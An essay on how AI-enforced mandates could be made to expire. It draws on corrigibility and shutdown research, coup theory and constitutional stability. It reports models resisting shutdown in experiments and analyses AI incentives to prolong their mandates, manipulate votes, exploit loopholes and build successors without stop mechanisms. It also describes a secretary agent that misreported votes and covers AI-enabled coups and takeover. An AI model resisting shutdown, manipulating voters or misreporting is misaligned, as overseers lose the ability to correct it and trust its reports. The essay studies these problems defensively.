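When something essential depends on renewal, a forgotten or mistimed renewal can do as much harm as a deliberate refusal. Ethereum had such an accident in 2019, when its difficulty bomb took effect at a time nobody expected, according to *EIP-2515*, a proposal for a more predictable timer. Conner (2019), in *EIP-2384*, traced the first noticeable effect to 5 October 2019. The average time between blocks rose from 13.1 to 14.3 seconds within about 300,000 blocks, and he forecast 20 seconds by the end of December and at least 30 from February. The Istanbul upgrade on 7 December did not postpone the bomb, so the developers needed another upgrade, Muir Glacier, 26 days later.

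The network slowed gradually and did not stop, which gave the developers almost three months to act. A chip that shut down at midnight would give no such warning. A licence that slowed the chip in stages would be safer, but it would also let a regime keep using the chip after its mandate had expired. A lapse is most dangerous where the expiring systems run the services that people need in order to renew them. If the border country's AI systems also managed its electricity and telephones, a missed deadline could prevent the assembly from meeting to correct the mistake.

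An accident can also weaken the limit. Muir Glacier postponed the timer by four million blocks, the longest of the six delays, and this time the developers did not cut the miners' reward. In the forum thread *EIP-2384 Difficulty Bomb Delay*, one participant objected that the delay gave the developers too much leeway to stall without consulting the community again. Another replied that nobody wanted to stall. Both may have been right. A regime that had just restored the electricity after a missed renewal would find it easy to win a longer term.

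## AI systems told to stop or to obey the present majority

Browsers and licensed chips enforce an end date from outside the system it limits. Drafters of an AI-enforced mandate could also put the limit in the AI systems' instructions, by writing an end date into their goal or by telling them to do whatever the present majority validly decides.

Suppose the ruler who closed the border also left a law of succession that allows only his descendants to be head of state. AI systems check every claim to the office, keep the state's records and direct the guards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2031 and ends on 31 December 2050, unless at least 60 percent of those who vote during the final year choose to renew it.

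### Why a system might prolong its own mandate

A timer can switch off a simple machine because the machine cannot plan to prevent it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses an agent that takes whichever action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of success, its utility function. On almost any measure, the agent will score higher if it keeps working than if it stops, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. It also has a reason to prevent its programmers from changing the measure. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct or stop it.

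If the succession system is measured by how many years a descendant holds office, 2051 counts as much as 2050, and the end date is an obstacle. The system could campaign for renewal, read the clause narrowly or hand its work to a machine that the clause doesn't cover.

The drafters could remove this reason by counting only the years up to 2050. The system would then gain nothing from carrying on. But it would also have no reason to spend effort shutting down the guards it had programmed, since it would lose nothing if they kept turning away rival candidates.

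An AI system told to stop enforcing a law after a set period would also need to know the current date. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having fresh copies of the original system judge the hard cases. A copy started in 2060 without being told that 29 years had passed would mistakenly keep applying the succession law.

Soares and colleagues think a penalty for deception would not solve the problem. An agent that loses points for deception can still gain by misleading people in ways the definition leaves out, so it has a reason to look for them. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a system that has no reason to resist.

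In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the evidence for a general danger is thin. In the most thorough experiment he reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since replaced by newer models, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over any other.

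Researchers at Google DeepMind then got three leading models to stop resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply or by giving the reason for the shutdown. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions with no clear ranking. The succession system would have a similar conflict between twenty years of instructions to uphold the ruler's line and one clause telling it to stop. The drafters could reduce the risk by giving the clause explicit priority and stating the reason for it.

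Thorstad also points out that the models in this experiment could do no significant harm. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Keeping a dynasty in office past its legal term would be much less severe, so his doubts about catastrophe are only weak evidence that an AI system wouldn't do that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds a caution that does apply here, which is that even if most goals one could write down favour staying switched on, this is little evidence of how a particular system will behave.

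### Paying the system to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues studied a system with a stop button and listed five things its utility function should achieve. The system should stop when somebody presses the button, and until then it should do its job. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and it should make sure any machines it builds obey the button too. For the succession law, failure to renew takes the place of pressing the button.

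Rewarding an AI system for stopping works only if the reward matches what the system expects from carrying on, even as its prospects change. If the reward is smaller, the system will try to prevent people from pressing the stop button. If it is larger, the system will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm until they do.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference to keep them equal. The designers add an adjustment to the score for stopping:

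adjustment = (score expected if the system continues) − (score expected if it stops)

Suppose the succession system expects 100 points from continuing and 20 from an orderly closure. The adjustment adds 80 points to closure, so the system expects 100 either way and would not give up any points to sway the renewal vote.

The same adjustment gives the system no reason to make sure that the machines it builds will stop. Suppose it can produce new guard machines slightly faster by leaving out the part that makes them stop when the law expires. This raises the value of continuing from 100 to 101. The value of stopping falls from 20 to minus 1,000, because the machines would carry on after expiry. The adjustment becomes 1,101, so the system expects 101 points whether it continues or stops, and it leaves the part out to gain the extra point. Soares and colleagues proved that an indifferent agent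 will accept any gain in normal operation, however small, no matter how much it reduces the agent's ability to shut down.

Later work found related problems. *Human Control* (2023) concludes that indifferent agents don't prepare for being told to stop, so they may build other agents that nobody can correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses a simple version of the method in which the agent may still have a reason to avoid situations where the button exists.

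Before it learns the button's state, an indifferent agent acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. The succession system would therefore plan as if renewal were certain. It would not train human clerks to take over the records, or prepare an open election for 2051, unless somebody gave it those tasks separately.

Soares and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they call managing the news. In their example, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it just watches. It can also build an arm that presses the agent's stop button whenever the coin lands tails. Once the arm exists, an unpressed button always means heads, so the agent expects 10 points when the button stays unpressed. The adjustment gives it the same score for stopping, so the arm raises its expected score to 10 without affecting the coin.

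An indifferent succession system would have a similar reason to make renewal fail if the dynasty had done badly by its measure, and to remove anything that might make renewal fail if the dynasty had done well. So it might interfere with the vote just when the dynasty was strongest.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second problem. They expected the problem with newly built machines to be harder to fix, because it follows from the balancing itself.

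### Agents that do not mind how long they run

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the difficulty a more general form, which Thorstad explains. Thornley's agent can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone else will. He makes six assumptions, most of them standard conditions on rational choice. The most contested is that the agent cares only about the results it expects, not about whether it interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the result with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers the result with the button pressed.

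Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a request from people gives an agent reason to stop because it is evidence that they have seen a danger, and an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply.

This reply fits a failed renewal vote better than a law that expires without a vote. If most voters rejected the succession law, the system would learn something about what living people want. It would learn almost nothing about that from the law expiring on 31 December 2050 without a vote, because the ruler chose that date twenty years earlier.

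The system will also not have encountered expiry in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled an agent that could have learned any of many goals that fit its training equally well. They showed that in some unfamiliar situations, few of those goals favour shutting down. Thorstad objects that real systems learn general concepts, and that one which won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake either. If he is right, engineers could prepare the system by rehearsing many smaller expiries, although they could never rehearse the real one.

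Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one twenty-year history to another, but it has no preference between a twenty-year history and a forty-year one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026 with agents that collected coins in small grid games and could press a button to make the game longer. They rewarded the agents for spreading their choices evenly across the available lengths and for collecting as many coins as they could within each length. The agents came close to the best possible result on both counts.

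Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much, since they choose the shorter game about half the time even when the longer one offers many more coins. For an AI-enforced mandate, part of that loss is intended, because a succession system should be willing to give up the benefits of another twenty years.

The researchers measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices, which is highest when every length is equally likely. Given a choice between twenty and forty years, a system that chose each half the time would score 1 bit, the maximum, while one that always stopped after twenty years would score zero. Training of this kind might remove the motive to hold on to power, but the system would need separate training to stop on the set date.

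*Absolutist AI* (2023) instead gives the system a duty not to interfere with anyone pressing its stop button and a duty to comply when they do, even if it would prefer that nobody pressed it. The designers no longer have to balance anything, but they have to word the duties precisely, because the system still has a motive to look for loopholes. If the succession system had a duty not to interfere with the vote, it would have to know whether publishing a flattering history of the dynasty in 2050 counted as interference.

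*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose final goal is its own shutdown. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious. Such a system would be unlikely to keep running after its mandate ended, but it might try to end a mandate that the public still wanted.

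### Systems that build their successors

Over twenty years, engineers would probably replace the succession system many times, and AI systems might do much of the engineering. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem while asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that its AI systems would refuse to help, but a system that refused might still help build a successor that didn't. The paper's possible solution is for each system to refuse to build a successor unless that successor has the same guarantee.

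An expiry date could pass from each AI system to its successor in the same way, but small failures would accumulate. If engineers replaced the system every six months, there would be about 40 handovers by the end of 2050. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of preserving the date, the date would have about a 67 percent chance of surviving them all. At 99.9 percent, it would have about a 96 percent chance. These figures are illustrative and assume that failures are accidental, whereas a regime that wanted to remove the date would have about 40 opportunities.

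Patell and Guest expect such a chain of guarantees to be extremely hard to build. Developers can't yet make a single system refuse certain requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training behind its refusals. The chain would also take away people's ability to change the systems' goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Every generation would then defend any mistake in the original rule, such as a date typed as 2150 instead of 2050.

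They also warn that a method for fixing how AI systems behave indefinitely could preserve bad principles as well as good ones. A regime that could pass down its end date could pass down the closed border in the same way. If the mandate instead lapsed whenever a system was replaced, as an aviation tool's qualification lapses when its maker changes the tool, the end date would not need to be passed from system to system. But somebody would then have to approve every new system, so people would have to decide on renewal much more often than every twenty years.

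### Who counts as the present majority

An instruction to do what the present majority validly decides contains no date for a system to evade. But such deference is safe only to the extent that the system has no stake in what the majority wants, because a system with a goal of its own has a reason to influence the people it obeys. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that an agent that lets people amend its goals gains an incentive to manipulate them into amendments that make its work easier.

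The designers must also define the majority, which becomes harder if the law gives votes to digital people, minds that run on computers and can be copied. Suppose ten million people vote on the succession law, and 5.5 million want to end it. One digital supporter of the dynasty starts copying herself, and the number of copies doubles every day. After 20 days there are more than a million of them, and the supporters have a majority, though nobody has changed their mind.

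Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a similar problem among countries that run an AGI project together. Once a country could create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers, one vote per person would give power to whichever country grew its population fastest. But one vote per country would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. The author therefore favours fixing each country's votes when the project begins, with more for larger countries.

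Forethought concedes that fixed weights could become very disproportionate. Suppose two regions of five million people each receive half the votes, and one later grows to fifty million. A resident of the larger region then has a tenth of the voting power of a resident of the smaller one, and five million people can block a change that fifty million want. The founders' choice of weights would also still determine whose wishes count most long after their deaths. Resetting the weights every twenty years would limit the distortion but would again reward regions for growing quickly before each reset.

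The drafters of the succession law could apply the same idea to individuals and give all copies of one person a single shared vote. They would then have to decide whether a copy that had lived apart for ten years had become a different person.

The threshold also matters, because under the 60 percent renewal rule just over 40 percent of voters can end the law. A regime with 45 percent real support would have to gain another 15 points, by persuasion or fraud, to renew the law, but only a little over 5 if renewal took a simple majority. If the law instead had no end date and repeal needed 60 percent, just over 40 percent of voters could keep the dynasty in power.

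A regime that governs through AI systems might also shape what people think. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) mentions research that found models' political answers tend to influence users. If the systems that enforced the succession law also answered citizens' everyday questions, a vote for renewal might partly reflect the systems' influence. Instructing the systems to obey the majority cannot correct for this, because they would also obey a majority that the regime had persuaded.

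If the regime controlled the count, the system would obey whatever result the regime reported. It could check that result only if somebody outside the regime had collected other evidence.

A majority may also vote to give up its own power. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, though the figure was 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. If a majority in 2051 told the systems to obey the ruler's grandson forever, the systems would need a rule for whether a majority in 2052 could reverse that order. The drafters could let each majority decide anything except to take away the next majority's power to decide, but this exception would itself be a permanent rule.

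### The day after expiry

On 1 January 2051, the succession system has to decide whether to keep rejecting candidates from outside the ruler's family. Suppose 55 percent of those who voted during 2050 chose to renew the law, or nobody held a vote. If the system works as its designers intended, its decision depends on the instructions it received in 2031.

| Instruction | 55 percent voted to renew | No vote held |
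|---|---|---|
| Stop on the end date unless 60 percent vote to renew | Stops enforcing the law | Stops enforcing the law |
| Obey the present majority, and follow the clause if there has been no vote | Keeps enforcing the law | Stops enforcing the law |
| Enforce the law until a majority votes to end it | Keeps enforcing the law | Keeps enforcing the law |

The second row depends on what "validly" means. If a decision is valid only under the ruler's own rules, a 55 percent vote does not count as a renewal and the system stops. If a simple majority of votes overrides the ruler, the system continues. A stricter reading would require a majority of everyone entitled to vote, which 55 percent of the votes cast would reach only if turnout were above about 91 percent.

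The instruction also determines whether the regime has a reason to hold the vote or to avoid it. Under the first row, the dynasty needs a vote to keep its legal claim. Under the third, the dynasty is safest if no vote ever takes place, and citizens who want change need somebody willing and able to organise one.

A system that gained from continuing would exploit any ambiguity in the text. If 55 percent voted for renewal, it could reach the required 60 percent by declaring about 19 percent of the no votes invalid. If no vote was held, it could rule that a flood had postponed the vote and that the term continued until one took place. A system indifferent to continuing would try neither, but any guard machines it had built without a stop command might remain at the palace gates after the term ended.

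Even a system that stops on time needs a definition of stopping. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a shutdown signal while it is constructing a building. If it immediately drops the controls of its heavy machinery, it may injure people nearby, but if it has to dismantle the building first, part of it must keep running for days.

The succession system faces the same choice at midnight. If it simply stopped, nobody might have a clear right to the office, and the state's records might close when the law lapsed. It could keep the records open and let the last head of state act as caretaker for 90 days while citizens held an open election. But that caretaker would be the ruler's grandson, who would still command the guards, so the caretaker period would need its own end date, with no provision for extending it.

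### Documents that their owners can rewrite

AI companies already write down how their systems should respond to correction. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Claude's Constitution, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for its models. McMullan and Frazier, who compared the two documents in August 2026, explain that the companies use them at several stages of training, for example to decide which behaviour to reward. Neither document is an AI-enforced mandate, because the companies can change the text and train new models on it, and people can ignore what the models tell them.

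*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, examines the version of Claude's Constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. According to the essay, the whole document is built around human oversight, so that people can always shut Claude down, and it also tells Claude to resist illegitimate attempts to concentrate power, including Anthropic's.

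The essay's main objection is that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the text, and nobody outside the company can stop Anthropic from rewriting it. The essay describes the Model Spec similarly, as a company's guidance for its own product, and calls OpenAI wise for not naming it a constitution.

McMullan and Frazier find that the Model Spec tells models always to follow its commands, while Claude's Constitution allows for cases in which Claude judges some part of the constitution to be unethical. A succession system trained on OpenAI's pattern should stop on the law's expiry date, whatever it thought of the result. One trained on Anthropic's might conclude that ending the law would cause disorder. Whether it then stopped would depend on how firmly its instructions put human correction ahead of its own judgement.

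Easy revision helps a company to correct mistakes, but it would also let a regime delete an end date. *The Enlightened Absolutists* warns that good limits could vanish when a company's leaders change, as Frederick the Great's reforms did in Prussia after his death. It suggests an outside board of five to seven members that could delay a deployment by 90 days. Patell and Guest suggest that governments adopt public procedures for changing a model's specification, and audit any removal of a guarantee. Either measure would make it harder for a regime to delete an end date unnoticed. MacAskill has the opposite concern, that bad rules will last, and a dead ruler's law also needs someone living who has the right to revise it.

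A legislature might try to require an end date in such documents. McMullan and Frazier argue that in the United States this could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because AI constitutions partly express their authors' values. They expect a law that dictates wording to be less likely to survive a legal challenge than one that regulates conduct. By that reasoning, Congress could more safely require AI systems to stop enforcing expired laws than tell a company which sentence to add. The government could also refuse to buy models whose specifications lacked an end date.

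### What AI agents wrote about ending an agent

People may also ask AI systems to help draft these rules. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked models to write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. They ran 40 sessions in April 2026 with models from six families, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. In each session, a single model played every character, such as an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian character called the Hegemon. The characters proposed articles, criticised them and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote a draft, and the others voted on it point by point.

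The sessions produced 627 clauses, of which 86, from 38 sessions, dealt with terminating an agent. Only 18 of the 86 specified who could do it. Another 27 required due process or some kind of judgement without specifying who would judge. Two-fifths set no test beyond forbidding "arbitrary" termination. The models borrowed the language of human rights law but omitted the court that usually comes with it.

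These clauses are weak evidence that the models value their own survival. Ricaud and Galushko connect the protection against termination to the task they had set, writing the rights, duties and limits of an AI nation. An AI assistant helped the researchers sort the clauses by topic. When two researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 into themes, they agreed on only 64 percent, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

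The gap still matters to anyone who drafts an expiring mandate with such help. A clause that forbids arbitrary termination without naming anyone who may terminate could protect the system after its term ends. The succession law would have to specify who decides that the term is over.

Several of the draft constitutions required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier state or rewrote its values. None addressed whether consent given before such a change would bind the resulting system. The same question arises when engineers replace a system that has agreed to an end date. Only 13 of the 40 sessions produced any provision about humans, and Ricaud and Galushko conclude that whoever convenes the exercise has to ask for human accountability explicitly.

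The secretary also misreported some votes and gave more weight to whichever character spoke first. That was always the expert on digital rights, because the software ran the characters in alphabetical order of file name. This expert supplied 36 percent of the clauses the researchers could trace to a source, compared with about 15 percent for each of the other regular debaters. An AI system that recorded a renewal debate and counted the votes could change the result in the same way, without any goal of its own.

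## What keeps an expiry clause in force

Even if an AI system obeys the end date in its instructions, that date holds only until somebody rewrites them. Laws, treaties and software have the same weakness, because somebody can nearly always change the text. The table compares nine limits.

| Limit | Who could remove or defeat it | Who gained from keeping it | Default outcome | Outside keyholder | Result |
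|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim terms, 1964 | The US, by refusing new terms | The other members | US majority continues | No, though the US needed partners | US majority ended in 1973 |
| Review of the UN Charter, 1955 | Any permanent member, by refusing to ratify changes | Members without a veto | Veto continues | No | No conference |
| Texas agencies | The legislature | The legislature | Agency closes | Yes, the legislature | Most continued, 96 abolished or merged |
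| Section 702 surveillance | Congress and the president | Critics, and members seeking concessions | Power lapses, existing permissions last up to a year | Yes, Congress | Renewed until 2026, then lapsed |
| Maryland's convention vote, 1950 | The legislature, by not acting | Underrepresented cities and suburbs | Old constitution continues | No | No convention until 1967 |
| Enabling Act, 1933 | The cabinet, once it controlled the Reichstag | The other parties | Lawmaking returns to the Reichstag | Yes at first, none after July 1933 | Extended three times |
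| Presidential term limits since 2000 | Assemblies, courts or voters | Rivals for the office | Somebody else takes office | In some countries | About two in nine presidents who reached the limit outstayed it |
| Website certificates | Browser makers | Browser makers and users | Browsers warn visitors away | Yes, issuers and browser makers | Limit holds and is getting shorter |
| Ethereum's difficulty bomb | Most of the network's operators | Supporters of proof of stake | Network slows down | No | Postponed six times, then the switch took place |

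The Enabling Act's expiry was as automatic on paper as a Texas agency's, but that did not keep its expiry clause in force. Leaving renewal to the Reichstag did not protect the clause either, because the cabinet soon controlled the Reichstag. A Texas agency has no comparable way to choose the legislators who vote on its future.

The limits that lasted were mostly ones that people with the power to remove them preferred to keep. Texas legislators could cancel every agency's end date in one bill, but the dates give them influence over the agencies. Browser makers could accept certificates that last longer, but their own users would then face more risk. This preference can be weak. Congress could have kept the deadlines on the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers in 2006, but it made most of those powers permanent. The nine cases differ in so many other ways that they can only suggest a pattern, but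 political scientists have a theory that would explain it.

### Why a ruler would keep a limit he could break

*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) asks what could bind a whole society as the ropes bound Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a ruler who can repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him. Courts do not solve the problem, because a ruling against the ruler has no effect unless officials and soldiers carry it out. Levinson therefore asks why a device that protects a promise should last any longer than the promise itself.

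A limit can be self-enforcing. Political scientist Barry Weingast uses the term for a democratic constitution that survives because the people with the power to disrupt it choose not to. In a 1997 article that Levinson cites, he treats their choice as a coordination problem. A ruler can survive the anger of one group if the others stay loyal, so no group wants to resist alone.

Suppose the regime that runs the closed border deletes the clause that would end the border rule after 20 years. The regime can survive resistance from either the army or the civil service, but not from both. Each group values keeping the clause at 10 points and would lose 4 points by resisting, through danger and lost pay, whether or not the resistance works. If the army puts the chance that the civil service will resist at q, it expects to gain 10q − 4 by resisting, so it will resist only if q is above 40 percent.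 If each group expects the other to stay quiet, neither resists, although each would gain 6 points if both did.

A fixed date helps because everybody knows when to act. Without one, a soldier has to judge whether a ruler who has gradually taken more power has now gone too far, and guess whether others agree. If the mandate ends on 31 December and the machines are still turning people back on 1 January, the breach is public and hard to dispute. Levinson similarly describes elections as a focal point for organising a rebellion if officials ignore the result. In the example, both groups would resist if a date raised each group's estimate of q from 30 to 50 percent.

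The regime can respond by bribing one group. If it gave the army 7 points to stay loyal, the army would do better to accept than to gain 6 by resisting, even if it were certain that the civil service would act. The regime can also act before the expiry date, as the German cabinet did in 1934 and El Salvador's ruling party did in 2021. A date draws attention to one day, so drafters should name other events that count as breaches. For example, the clause could end the border rule at once if the regime changed who may vote on renewal.

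The theory also predicts that limits hold better when people have less to lose. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a constitution has to lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains that citizens who see a government as a threat to their property or welfare will often support unconstitutional action against it. Officials who expected prison after expiry would likewise fight it much harder than officials who expected only to lose their jobs.

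Levinson adds other ways a limit can grow stronger over time. Parties that expect to alternate in power may obey a rule because each will want the other to obey it later. People also invest in existing arrangements, as lawyers and campaigners have done with the recurring votes on American surveillance law, and would lose that investment if the arrangements ended.

The same mechanisms can strengthen the regime. Levinson cites an account in which James Michael Curley, mayor of Boston, and Robert Mugabe, the ruler of Zimbabwe, used harsh policies and rhetoric to encourage their opponents to leave. A regime that controlled exit permits could let only its critics out, and after 20 years most of the remaining voters might sincerely want to renew.

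The legal scholar Josh Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, argues that people accept constitutional limits partly out of material interest and partly because they feel a moral duty to abide by their community's decisions. These motives are hard to separate, since a general who refuses to join a coup may be both dutiful and afraid.

Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. That exception led to a civil war, so a constitution can hold on most matters and still fail on the one with the highest stakes. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight. A limit is easy to call self-enforcing once it has survived, but few people would have known in 1933 how many German officials were ready to refuse.

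### When machines replace the people who could refuse

The army and the civil service in the example consist of people who can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what happens when AI systems take over their work. Davidson discusses the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Davidson first explains how coups work among humans, drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they gather the commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, the silence makes the claim more believable. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most soldiers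 prefer the old government, because those soldiers cannot safely find out that they are the majority.

An expiry date works against rulers who plot to stay in power, because every soldier knows in advance that they have no right to stay past it. But the date matters only to someone who can decide whether to obey. If the machines that guard the border follow the ruler's instructions, the chance that the army resists is zero both before and after the date, and the civil service would have to resist alone.

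Human guards lose the power to stop a regime by refusing orders well before machines replace them all. Suppose the regime can hold the border as long as 60 percent of its guards obey. If all the guards are human, a little over 40 percent of them can stop it by refusing. If machines do half the work, more than 80 percent of the remaining human guards would have to refuse. Once machines do 60 percent of the work, the regime no longer needs any human guards.

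Economic and administrative pressure would weaken too. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. The military government needed the rest of society to keep the country working, but a regime with sufficiently capable AI systems might replace the people who would not cooperate. Such a regime would also have less need to justify itself, because it would not have to persuade the AI systems that its policies serve a worthy cause.

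Some current protections depend on human fear and conscience. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on executive branch officials. The article points out that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for the kind of human disobedience that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. It suggests that each country might do well to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, even if it does not trust them.

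American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but Davidson thinks that under current law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that autonomous weapons in the United States are governed only by a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time.

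A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI systems has to trust them, and cannot easily use people to control them during the takeover. The commenter therefore expects a human takeover to make it much easier for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves. A cautious ruler might keep human officers for that reason, and those officers could refuse an order to ignore an expiry date. This protection is weak, since rulers have often taken larger risks to stay in office, and the ruler might believe that the systems were safe.

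The public could also lose the will to resist. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with designed preferences, and thinks people may also become able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator could then rule a population that supported him, without needing surveillance. An expiry clause would still require a vote every 20 years, but everyone would sincerely vote to renew the rules.

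A regime would still need some human cooperation. It would need engineers to train its systems until AI systems could do that work, and it might need foreign chips. The engineers and chip suppliers would have more power before the machines take over than on the day the mandate expires, so they would have to insist on the clause, and on some protection for it, while the regime still needed them.

### The chance that a clause survives

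If a regime has a probability p of removing the clause at each renewal, the clause survives n renewals with probability (1 − p)^n. With a renewal every 20 years, there are five in a century and 50 in 1,000 years. The first two rows of the table use historical rates.

| Chance of removal at each renewal | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 percent | 1 percent | Almost none | 16 years |
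| Two in nine (22 percent) | 28 percent | Almost none | 55 years |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 8 percent | 270 years |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 61 percent | 1,380 years |
| 0.1 percent | 99.5 percent | 95 percent | 13,900 years |
| 0.0014 percent | 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 1 million years |

The first row comes from *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012), which estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within 16 years. If they failed at a steady rate, 42 percent would last 20 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* similarly estimates that more than half of all constitutions end before 20 years. The second row treats a renewal like the end of a president's last term.

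Both rates are rough guides. People sometimes replace a constitution because they have written a better one, and a term limit comes due more often than every 20 years. Still, a clause with a 5 percent chance of removal at each renewal would be much safer than either. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of removal at each renewal would have to be about one in 72,000, which is too low to verify by watching a few renewals.

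Longer intervals between renewals protect the clause only if the renewals themselves put it at risk. Suppose each renewal carries a 5 percent risk of ending the clause, however far apart the renewals are. With renewals every 10 years, the clause has a 60 percent chance of lasting a century and a 0.6 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. With renewals every 50 years, the chances are 90 and 36 percent. But a regime might instead attack the clause at any time, as the German cabinet did. If that risk builds up steadily to 5 percent over 20 years, the clause has a 77 percent chance of lasting a century whatever the interval, and longer intervals would only make people wait longer to escape a rule they disliked.

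The formula assumes that p never changes, that each renewal is independent of the last, and that nobody restores a clause once a regime has removed it. The first assumption is the least realistic. If p began at 20 percent and halved at each renewal, as people grew used to the clause and organised around it, the clause would have about a 65 percent chance of lasting forever. If p began at 1 percent and doubled at each renewal, as the regime tightened its control, the clause would have a 72 percent chance of lasting a century but only an 18 percent chance of lasting 140 years, and it would certainly end at the next renewal. A clause can last indefinitely only if p keeps falling quickly enough.

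Renewals are also unlikely to be independent, because they all depend on the same original design. Suppose the drafters think their design is equally likely to be good, with p at 0.1 percent, or bad, with p at 20 percent. The average p is about 10 percent, and a clause with that constant risk would have a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. The drafters' clause has a 48 percent chance, nearly all of it from the possibility that the design is good. Most bad designs would fail within the first century, when people who remembered the drafting might still be alive to repair them.

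### Does the clause apply to itself?

If drafters pushed p close to zero, they would have made a permanent rule. Suppose the border country's charter says that every rule enforced by AI systems ends after 20 years unless voters renew it. That clause may or may not have an end date of its own.

An expiry clause with no expiry date of its own lets past generations bind later ones, which it was meant to prevent. A large majority in 2150 might want a permanent ban on biological weapons and be unable to enact one. The defence is that the clause removes only the power to bind later generations and leaves every majority free to renew a rule as often as it likes. That defence is weaker for protections that a deadlocked assembly could let lapse by accident.

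If the clause itself can expire, the regime can easily evade it by preventing a vote on the clause, letting it lapse on 31 December and enacting a border rule with no end date on 1 January. Drafters could partly prevent this by providing that no existing rule outlives the clause, so that the border would open when the clause lapsed. That provision would not cover rules the regime made afterwards.

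A third possibility is to let people amend the clause, but slowly. If removal needed majorities in two votes 20 years apart, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of passing, both would pass 9 percent of the time. But El Salvador's ruling party removed a similar delay by waiting it out once. The amendment procedure therefore needs protection too, as does whatever protects it.

Among humans, an expiry clause ultimately depends on people who would resist changing it. Levinson thinks such resistance may protect a procedure better than it protects a particular policy, partly because people who disagree about outcomes can all benefit from a settled way to decide. An expiry clause is a procedure, which counts in its favour, but it would also frustrate some majorities. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2025) discusses the long-standing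 criticism that such rules are undemocratic and connects the rules with a constitution's stability.

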